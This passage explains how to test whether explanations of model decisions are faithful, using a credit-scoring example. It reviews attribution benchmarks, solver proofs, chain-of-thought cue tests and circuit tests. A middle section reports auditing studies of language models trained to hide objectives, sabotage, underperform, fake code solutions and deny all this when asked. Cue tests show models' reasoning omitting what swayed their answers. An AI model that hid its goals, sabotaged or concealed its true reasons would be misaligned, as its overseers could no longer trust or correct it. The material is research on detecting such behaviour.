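Despite these theorems, Shapley values are correct about the difference from a reference applicant, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about small changes. A removal test has the same limit because it moves features all the way to the reference value. A good deletion curve therefore doesn't show what happens if the applicant earns £1,000 more. The theorems don't apply to linear models or to the credit model, whose yes/no factors cannot change slightly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different negative result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that giving a single number to the whole group avoids the problem. In the credit model, high debt and missed payments would get 3 as a group, and short history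 would get 1. These numbers exactly predict the effect of removing any combination of whole groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise testers to define the question and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, for instance, one can run the model at n random values of that feature within a distance δ of the current one. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting a change of size ε is at least

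1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a chance of 92%. For ten features that may act together, the same precision takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The lender already follows this advice when it tests its letters, using three runs for a letter with two factors.

### What the tester has to report

Since each of these choices can reverse a result, a statement such as "the explanations passed a deletion test" means little without them. For the credit letters, a complete report would contain the following:

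| Choice | Entry for the credit letters |
|---|---|
| Output | the score s, not the decision |
| Ranking | Shapley values against the applicant with no factors; ties in the order D, M, H, F |
| Replacement value | 0 for every factor, because that applicant would be approved |
| Steps | one factor at a time, until none is left |
| Model | the one that made the decisions, without retraining or fine-tuning |
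| Comparison | the average of all 24 orders |
| Summary | average drop for each applicant, then the average over applicants |
| Cases | all denials in one quarter |

A lender with a larger model should also report the model's accuracy after random removals, so that readers can judge how strange the altered inputs were. For images, the comparison should include removing random blocks as well as random pixels. If more than one replacement value is defensible, the tester should run the test with each and report all the results. If the ranking of two explanation methods changes between these runs, the test hasn't shown that either is more faithful, and the lender has to decide which comparison its applicants need.

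## Comparing explanations with known reasons

A perturbation test shows how a model responds to altered inputs, but the tester still has to judge whether the response supports the explanation. If she already knew the model's reasons, she could compare the explanation with them directly. She can know them if someone built them into the model, if a solver can prove which features determine the decision, or if the model is simple enough to read. But the model with known reasons is often not the one the lender uses, and an explanation method that works well on one may not work well on the other.

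### Data with a known rule

The approach that takes the least effort is to generate data from a known rule, train a model on them, and treat the features in the rule as the correct explanation. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa creates tables of 10,000 rows and 48 features in which one of up to twelve rules determines each row's label. An explanation scores well if it includes the features in the row's rule and few others, and ranks the features correctly. So far, Moustafa has made only a preliminary comparison of LIME and anchors.

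A trained model may have learned something other than the rule that generated its data. Suppose a tester generates loan records with the credit formula, 3 · max(D, M) + H, and the people with high debt (D) are exactly those who move often (F). A model that computes 3 · max(F, M) + H then gives the right answer for every record, so checking its accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. The benchmark counts a faithful explanation of this model, which names frequent moves, as an error and gives full marks to an unfaithful one that names high debt.

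Models' imperfect accuracy adds to the problem. Moustafa's score gives more weight to more complex datasets, with complexity based on how poorly a trained model predicted each one, so the heaviest weights seem to fall where the model is most likely to have missed the rule. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, raise a similar objection to OpenXAI, a popular toolkit for comparing explanation methods. The correct attributions for its synthetic data assume the most accurate possible model, which a trained model may not match.

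### Heat maps of synthetic mammograms

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested heat maps that explain the outputs of a network trained to detect lesions. They used 150 synthetic breast X-rays, half of which contained one lesion at a known position. Two methods produced the heat maps. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and records how the output changes, while Eigen CAM shows the main patterns in the network's intermediate values.

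Ablation CAM's maps overlapped more with the lesions. Lago and colleagues call this overlap plausibility. They don't conclude from it that the network used the lesions, and they test faithfulness, which they call fidelity, separately. They give the example of a flawed classifier that recognises sick patients by the patient information in the image background. A heat map that highlights this information misses the tumour but correctly shows what the classifier used.

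To test fidelity, they randomised the network's weights and, separately, blanked out the region that each map highlighted most. The network's accuracy fell when they blanked out Ablation CAM's regions but held up when they blanked out Eigen CAM's. This is better evidence for Ablation CAM than the overlap, although accuracy may also fall because the network has never seen images with blanked-out regions. One of their illustrations is less convincing. After the blanking, the heat map changed a lot but the prediction stayed the same, which they count as a sign of higher fidelity. But an unchanged prediction means the network didn't need the highlighted region, and a deletion test would count this against the map.

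They also recommend testing plausibility before fidelity and dropping methods as they fail. With the flawed classifier, testing in this order would discard the accurate heat map before anyone used it to find the flaw. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

### Networks with built-in reasons

Researchers can set a network's weights themselves to know the model's reasons and not just the rule behind the data. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. InterpBench offers transformers that researchers trained to follow a known algorithm, so their weights look more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's do.

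Lee and colleagues built small networks by hand for tabular data, each with a single kind of behaviour, as software developers write unit tests. One network adds up weighted features, another computes a logical OR, and in a third some features cancel the effect of others. A medical model might need this because a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of five methods' attributions, where 0 is perfect.

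| Method | Weighted sum, built by hand | OR, built by hand | Cancellation, built by hand | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| gradient times input | 0.000 | 3.287 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

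All five methods explain the weighted sum perfectly, so testing only that network would not show how they differ. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, does badly on the OR network. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the linear model it fits. But KernelSHAP and the method with sampled orders estimate the same Shapley values, so too few samples could explain the gap between them just as well.

The last two columns show that results on one network do not always hold on another. Sampled Shapley values handle cancellation clearly better than integrated gradients on the hand-built network, but the two methods are about equal on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few neurons, where the gradient becomes zero, while training spreads it over many.

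Even with a known formula, someone has to decide which attribution is correct. Lee and colleagues derive the expected numbers by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0. If a tester set our applicant's factors to the baseline one at a time, the expected attribution would be 1 for short history and 0 for everything else. Even the exact Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0) would then have a mean squared error of 1.125.

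The hand-built networks did expose a fault in how the widely used library Captum implements DeepLIFT, a method similar to integrated gradients. On a network with some irrelevant features, the default version had an error of 62.9, which fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues applied a normalisation step where the method's inventors had recommended it. On a trained network for the same task, the default version had an error of only 0.002, so nobody would have noticed the fault there.

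### Models with a trained-in shortcut

Lee and colleagues made two image datasets by placing shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the first, the backgrounds were unrelated to the objects. In the second, certain objects appeared more often with certain backgrounds, so a network could use the background as a shortcut. Integrated gradients put 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network on the object in the first dataset and 53% in the second.

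For a vision transformer, it was only 68% even when the backgrounds were unrelated to the objects. Either the transformer used the background anyway, or integrated gradients misplaced the attribution. To find out which, the tester can swap the backgrounds and see whether the outputs change. From the design of the data alone, she knows only that a shortcut was available, not whether the model used it.

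The text test uses a stronger shortcut. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. They made a second version that responded to the trigger more reliably but did worse on other tasks. On the second version, removing words one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, sampled Shapley values put 67% there, and integrated gradients put 4%. On the first, no method put more than 8% there. The methods ranked the same on both versions, but their scores depended heavily on how thoroughly the model had learned the shortcut.

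In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted more complicated reasons in 720 small language models. Each model learned to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, given ten fields, such as the car's year, colour and horsepower. The right answer followed a random decision tree that used one to four of those fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation that included none of the fields in the rule, and the rest learned no explanation. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that matched their tree in more than 95% of cases. They don't claim that the models contain anything like a tree, so the known reasons are only the fields that determine the answer.

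An automated investigator made up of two language models received ten cases with the model's answers and the output of at most one explanation tool. It then wrote a rule and used it to predict the model's other answers. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions in per cent.

| Information besides the ten cases | Model trained without explanations | Model gives true explanations | Model gives false explanations |
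|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a refined gradient method. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's intermediate values down into features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing follows the influence of such features through the network. Neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing helped. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the non-gradient signals they analysed, which mostly reflected which field was which or carried little information at all, and hardly varied with whether the rule used the field.

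Gradients gave a real but small gain. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten cases, without looking inside the model, reached 77.1% for models trained without explanations, almost as high as the investigator with gradients. The program had an advantage because it correctly assumed that the rule was a tree. Gradient methods were more useful for finding the right fields. On a combined score for naming all the right fields and no wrong ones, relevance patching reached 78%, compared with 62% for the ten cases alone.

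Zhong and colleagues regard the task as easier than a real audit because the fields have labels and the rules are short. They conclude that a method that fails here is unlikely to succeed on harder problems, but that success here doesn't guarantee success on them. The first conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the fine-tuned models may be unusual in ways that put some methods at a disadvantage.

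### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to pursue a hidden objective and ask others to find out what it is. The auditors' answer is an explanation of the model's behaviour, and the hidden objective is the oracle used to check it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly tried to exploit its scoring system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective. In another game from 2025, access to only the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

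People cannot play the same game again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore introduced language-model agents that do the searching. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess in two ways, one of which explicitly penalised confessions.

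The agent could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. In most experiments, the agent also had one other tool. Some tools gave it access to the model's internal values, and others used a second language model to generate many varied prompts. After investigating, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

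| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| chat and automatically varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| chat and automatically varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| chat and a modification of internal values meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Tools with access to the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessions. The same tools lowered the rate by about four percentage points for models with the stricter training. The average success rate across tools was lowest, at 22.2%, for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training.

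Tools could also find evidence that the agent didn't use. In one model that faked solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the inputs and outputs of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The success rate therefore measures the tool and the agent together. It is also a poor measure of false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty.

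*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. These numbers are very small, and by the calculation used earlier for the letters, no false alarms in two cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they did.

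A newer method can bring out a hidden behaviour without the auditor knowing or searching for the prompt that triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes the method, which trains the model a little further on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. Nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

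Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether success in these games carries over to behaviours nobody planted. They collected unexpected responses from ordinary language models and edited the prompts to find the cause. One model, asked to explain a piece of code, misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

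Each such experiment shows whether a particular edit changes the behaviour, which provides a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked a strong language model to predict the answers, first from the original conversation alone and then with one of three tools that had helped in auditing games. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and also after another language model spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

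They attribute the contrast to how planted behaviours show up inside a model. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, the word tends to appear in its internal values even when nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where it looks normal. The tools' output covered both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

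This is strong evidence against assuming that success carries over, but finding a secret and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks, and a tool could be good at one and useless for the other. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone who can run the model could make the edit and wouldn't need the tool. They see their test as a substitute for cases that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

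### Proving which features are enough

For some models, a tester can prove a statement about the decision instead of relying on planted reasons. The usual statement is that certain features are enough to fix it. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the model's decision f(x) on an input x if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S

The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. In the credit model, high debt alone guarantees a score of at least 3 and therefore a denial. The same is true of missed payments. Short history is not sufficient, because an applicant with only a short history scores 1 and gets the loan. Our applicant therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons, {D} and {M}.

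To check whether a set S is sufficient for a neural network's decision, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input with the same values on S but a different decision. In the most common networks, each neuron returns either a weighted sum or 0, so the solver can treat the network as a list of linear equations with a choice between two cases at every neuron. It calculates bounds on the score to rule out many combinations of choices at once. If it rules out every combination, it has proved that S is sufficient.

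To find a minimal set, the solver starts with all features fixed and releases them one at a time:

| Factor released | Factors still fixed | Can the model now approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | M, H, F | no | D stays free |
| M | H, F | yes, if D and M are both 0 | M is fixed again |
| H | M, F | no | H stays free |
| F | M | no | F stays free |

The result is {M}. If the solver releases missed payments first, the result is {D}. Both are proven, so the order of release determines which reason the applicant hears. This procedure needs one check per feature, so a picture with 784 pixels needs 784 checks.

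How hard each check is depends on the model. For a linear model, the solver gives every free feature its least favourable value and computes the score. For a single decision tree, it goes through the leaves once. A neural network can represent any logical formula, so checking whether a set is sufficient is as hard as proving that a formula is always true. This problem is coNP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With 100 neurons there are 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of choices, although good bounds usually eliminate most of them. Finding the smallest sufficient set is believed to be even harder, because the solver must both search through the possible sets and check them. Even for a single decision tree, that search is NP-hard.

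Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, which uses similar bounds, has computed exact Shapley values for up to 25 features. Checking whether one set is sufficient is a smaller task, so it may be possible with more features, but the amount of computation also grows with the number of neurons.

A proof can cover the deployed model itself, so the tester doesn't have to assume that results from another model apply to it. The tester still has to check that the lender runs the same weights and prepares the data the same way. Rounding can also matter, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for a score very close to the threshold.

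However, the proof covers every possible input, including some that never occur. If all the lender's applicants with a short history also had high debt, applicants with a short history would always be denied. The solver would still reject a short history as a sufficient reason if the model would approve someone with a short history and low debt, even though no such applicant exists. For models with many features, accounting for such nonexistent applicants can make the proven reasons much longer than customers need.

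The statement also has to be the one the applicant cares about. A letter that names only high debt gives a proven, minimal sufficient reason, but it fails the lender's test because the applicant has to undo every sufficient reason to get the loan. A solver can also prove which changes would get the loan approved, but the tester has to ask for that proof.

### Models that people can read

Rudin favors readable models, arguing that a separate explanation will sometimes be wrong and that people usually can't tell when. A lender that makes its decisions with a formula or a short list of rules avoids this problem because it can read the model's actual reasons.

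Using a readable model may reduce accuracy for some lenders but not for others. A lender can check this by training a readable and an unreadable model on the same records and comparing their predictions on loans that were not in those records. If the readable model does about as well, the extra testing that the unreadable one needs is hard to justify.

Lago and colleagues also mention using a readable model, such as a decision tree, to check explanation software. This is a good way to find programming errors, but the results for the weighted sum show that methods which are perfect on a simple model can differ widely on a slightly more complicated one. The test supports a claim about the lender's neural network only if that network behaves similarly to the readable model, and nobody knows whether it does.

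A lender that uses a readable model to make decisions still has to do some testing. It has to check that its program matches the published formula, which takes sixteen runs for the credit model. It also has to check the data, because a correct formula gives a wrong reason if the record of missed payments belongs to someone else. Finally, it has to test the letters, since four of the twelve letters based on Shapley values for the score failed even though anyone can read the credit model.

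A model is readable only if people can follow it. Three if-then rules are easy to follow, but a list of 200 rules or a weighted sum of 500 features may not be, even though nothing about it is hidden. If the lender says its loan officers can work out why the model refused someone, it can test this by giving them applications and the formula and counting how often they get the reason right.

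## Testing explanations of language models

People can ask a language model to explain its answers, but they can't read its reasons directly from its weights. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, writes out its reasoning and then answers "approve" or "deny". The reasoning is easy to believe because it is fluent and discusses the applicant's circumstances. The tester has to find out whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

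### Planting a cue

Suppose the language model approves a loan applicant whose only factor is a short credit history. The tester then adds a line to the application saying that a senior colleague thinks the answer is "deny", and runs the model again. This time the model denies the loan, and its reasoning mentions only the short history. Someone who reads the reasoning would not learn that the colleague's opinion changed the answer.

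Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a large version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out long reasoning before they answer. He first asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue. Then he picked a wrong option at random for each question, added a cue favouring it and asked again. He kept only the cases where the model switched to that option, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

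Young judged the reasoning using two procedures. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The second searched the accounts for phrases acknowledging the cue and sent only those without any to a panel of three language models. The table shows the share of accounts that each procedure counted as acknowledging the cue.

| Cue | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
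|---|---|---|---|
| the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes in this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| the question's metadata contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| the option comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
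| all five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor cue ranks second to last with one procedure and first with the other. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then finds its own argument for the same option. Sonnet had to decide whether that argument depended on the professor, which is a stricter and harder question. The ranking of the models also changes. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest rate of all 12 models with the phrase search (98.9%) but the seventh highest with Sonnet (68.3%).

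The rates range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with Sonnet as the judge. Young took the types of cue from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper that reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. His own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since. The rate from such a test therefore depends on the model, the wording of the cues and the judge.

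The result also depends on which text the tester examines. A rougher keyword count found the cue acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select a single option, and a short answer may not contain any reasons. Either way, a loan officer who sees only the final answer would rarely learn about the cue.

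Testing is also difficult because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence about faithfulness. Young used settings that reduce this variation, but he ran each version of a question only once. If 3% of the answers would have switched to the same wrong option without any cue, about one in eleven of his cases would have nothing to do with the cue, and omitting it from the explanation would be correct. The tester can measure how often such switches happen by repeating the questions without a cue.

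### What silence and mention can show

If the switch occurs reliably, an explanation that doesn't mention the cue leaves out something that affected the answer. The rest of the explanation may still be true. The colleague's opinion may have led the model to take the short history more seriously, in which case the short history is a true part of the explanation. Or the model may have settled on "deny" because of the colleague and then found a reason to support it. The model could give the same explanation, word for word, in both cases.

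In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that tests with cues confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a short text cannot contain everything that happens in a network. They ran the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the accounts failed. They then drew many accounts for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k accounts would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion and the model was gemma-3-4b-it, this probability rose to almost 0.9 with 16 accounts. Zaman and Srivastava see the increase as a sign that the accounts are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

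The argument is weaker than it looks, because the probability can't fall as k grows. If each account mentions the cue with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 13% and k = 16, this chance is 89%. The small models' curves stayed almost flat for the other two cues, an answer key in the metadata and black squares that mark an option. Zaman and Srivastava consider this difference evidence for their view, but a lower q would also produce it. With q = 1%, the chance after 16 accounts is only 15%. In any case, an applicant receives only one letter, so it doesn't help her that one of the other fifteen would have named the real reason.

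Their judge, the language model that looked for mentions of the cue, was also poor. It agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all these figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the accounts mentioned the cue, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their comparisons with other faithfulness tests on accounts that contained none of the cue's words, and the findings held.

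An explanation that mentions the colleague's opinion proves less than one that omits it. The model may bring up the opinion as a check on a decision it has already reached. The tester has also looked only for the factor she planted, so the explanation may still leave out another influence, such as the applicant's postcode.

The planted cues may also be atypical of what influences a model. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Since his own cues all point to wrong answers, his rates may overstate how often a model acknowledges influences it has no reason to question.

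### Changing the reasoning

A tester can also leave the question alone and alter the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a model of 175 billion parameters:

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer | whether the later sentences still matter |
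| insert a mistake and let the model continue from there | whether the answer follows the reasoning |
| replace the reasoning with dots | whether the extra computing time alone improves the answers |
| paraphrase the reasoning | whether the exact wording carries hidden information |

In one example, the model had to calculate 24% of 30%. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The model clearly followed the altered reasoning, since it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

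The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases for algebra problems, but in fewer than 10% for each of three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed it. Neither the computing time nor the wording therefore explains why reasoning helps.

The model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without any reasoning, so it didn't need the reasoning text, but that text may still have described correctly how the answer follows. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful. Their tests measure whether the model relies on the text, which is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

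*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a stricter version to 16 recent models. It removes one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changes (necessity), then presents each sentence alone to see whether it is enough to produce the answer (sufficiency). Faithful reasoning is supposed to have high necessity and low sufficiency. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, necessity was below 18%, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, did better.

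The credit model shows why this label can be unfair. Suppose a language model applies the lender's formula to our original applicant, who has all four factors, and writes: "High debt puts the score at 3 or more, which is enough for a denial. Missed payments would also put it at 3 or more." Both sentences are true, and each is enough to support the denial by itself, so the tester can remove either one and the other still supports it. The reasoning therefore has the lowest possible necessity and the highest possible sufficiency, yet it is a good explanation of the denial. Such redundancy is probably common in one of the paper's two tasks, classifying the sentiment of short texts, because several words in a text often indicate the same sentiment.

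Another approach changes the model instead of the text. The tester trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without reasoning. Sun calls such tests parametric and tests that alter the text contextual, and finds that the two are related but asymmetric. Zaman and Srivastava applied both to accounts that did not mention a cue. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the accounts they could test passed the unlearning test, while gemma-3-4b-it did better on the test that replaced the reasoning with dots. The unlearning test is lenient because an account passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If each step had a 15% chance of doing so by accident, an account with five steps would pass 56% of the time.

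Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a cue's influence passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model chooses the option in the cue, given the question x and the reasoning c. Let x′ be the question with the cue and c′ the reasoning that the model writes when it sees the cue. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the language model denies the applicant with a short history 10% of the time without the colleague's note. If the tester adds the note but keeps the reasoning the model wrote without it, the denial rate rises to 30%. If she leaves the note out but supplies the reasoning the model wrote after reading it, the rate rises to 60%. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50, so most of the colleague's influence passes through reasoning that never mentions him.

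With the professor cue, all three small models had an indirect effect clearly above zero on every task. This is good evidence that their reasoning influenced their answers. But the reasoning still isn't an adequate explanation for the lender's purposes, because the applicant would learn which arguments the model used but not that a note in her file led the model to use them.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

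A correct explanation of how a model decides should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turns this into a test called counterfactual simulatability. A predictor receives a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a changed question. For example, if the explanation attributes an applicant's denial to a short credit history, the predictor will expect the model to approve an otherwise identical applicant with a long one. The tester then runs the model on the changed question to check the prediction.

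The paper distinguishes precision (how often such predictions are right) from generality (how widely the explanation applies beyond the original case). If an explanation mentions only the short history, the predictor can't use it to predict anything about an applicant with high debt. The test excludes this case when calculating precision, so a very narrow explanation can be perfectly precise.

The predictor is usually another language model. One prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) states that the model's accuracy is imperfect, because a predictor that just solves the changed question would miss the model's errors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors. They predict the model's answers before and after they see the explanation, so the test can also show when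 an explanation misleads them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that explanations from every model it tested improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. The models' reasoning helped about as much as the explanations they write for users. This is some of the best evidence that models' own accounts contain information about their behaviour, though most of the errors remained even for the best models.

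The test must reliably establish whether a change to the prompt affects the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues, whose experiments with edited prompts appear in the previous section, draw 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as having an effect if it makes the behaviour at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as having no effect if the difference is at most 15 points. They discard the edits in between. This keeps chance variation out of the results, but it also removes the moderate effects that would be hardest to predict.

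They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models made better predictions on new prompts from a different source and on questions with planted cues, a type the training had not included. Earlier training methods had used planted cues, but success with these doesn't guarantee success in general. Karvonen and colleagues cite one method that gained 35 percentage points with planted cues but only 2 points in a more general test with benchmark questions. The results were mixed when they trained models to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to a lender than yes-or-no predictions.

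### Two metrics that disagree about half the time

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two published metrics on the same explanations from four language models. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, the metrics disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 48.3% of cases on average. Over all six datasets, they disagreed in 50.4% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would.

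One metric is the average of three scores. For the first, the model writes questions based on its explanation, and the tester checks whether the explanation answers them. For the second, the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and the tester checks whether its own answer changes. The third measures whether the model detects that it has too little information after five words it identifies as important are removed.

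The other metric uses only an explanation rewritten with as few edits as possible to support a different answer. The model reads it in a new session and answers the original question again. If the model switches to that different answer, the metric counts the original explanation as faithful.

Neither metric examines how the model reached its original answer. The first metric's questions test whether the explanation is self-contained, and even a false explanation can be if it is well written. The second metric's rewriting tests whether the model follows a text it is given. Suppose a model denied our applicant because of her debts, but its explanation was that she moves too often. The tester edits the explanation to say that she has lived at the same address for years. A model that follows the edited text may now approve her, and the false explanation would pass.

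The rate of disagreement also depends on the cut-off between faithful and unfaithful. The second metric gives a yes or no, but the first gives a number, so Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset and model. This should select roughly the top quarter. Yet for Llama-3.3-70B, 131 of about 310 ECQA explanations (42%) passed only the first metric, and others passed both. Presumably many explanations scored exactly at the cut-off.

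The models in this comparison are older and mostly small, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But the metrics are defined differently, so a better model doesn't remove the difference between them.

### Testing a proposed circuit

Researchers also explain language models by their internal mechanisms. They may propose a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to produce a certain behaviour. To test it, they run the model on the input of interest and on a reference input and record the internal values. Then they run the first input again, but replace all values outside the circuit with those from the reference run. If the output stays the same, the circuit can produce it without the rest of the network.

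The credit model can serve as a tiny network. Let four units a, b, h and f pass on high debt, missed payments, short history and frequent moves, and let the last step compute 3 · max(a, b) + h. For a proposed circuit, let N(K) be the score of the whole network when the units in K have their reference values. Let C(K) be the score when everything outside the circuit has its reference value as well. The three usual requirements are:

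faithful: C(∅) = N(∅)

complete: C(K) = N(K) for every set K of units in the circuit

minimal: for every unit u in the circuit, there is a set K of other units in it with C(K ∪ {u}) ≠ C(K)

Here ∅ is the empty set. In other words, the circuit must give the same score as the whole network, respond in the same way when parts of it fail, and contain nothing useless. For a real network, researchers require only approximate equality. The table shows four proposed circuits for our applicant, with the applicant with no factors as the reference.

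| Circuit | Score (whole network: 4) | Largest gap between C(K) and N(K) | Useless units |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, h | 4 | 3 | none |
| b, h | 4 | 3 | none |
| a, b, h | 4 | 0 | none |
| a, b, h, f | 4 | 0 | f |

All four circuits are perfectly faithful. Someone who found the circuit with a and h might report that the model denies the applicant because of her debt and short history, while a colleague who found the one with b and h would blame the missed payments. Only the completeness test shows that each has overlooked half of the mechanism. Removing a from the whole network leaves the score at 4 because b takes over, but removing it from the circuit with a and h lowers that circuit's score to 1. This test becomes laborious for larger circuits. A circuit with 20 units has more than a million sets to check, so researchers have to test only a sample.

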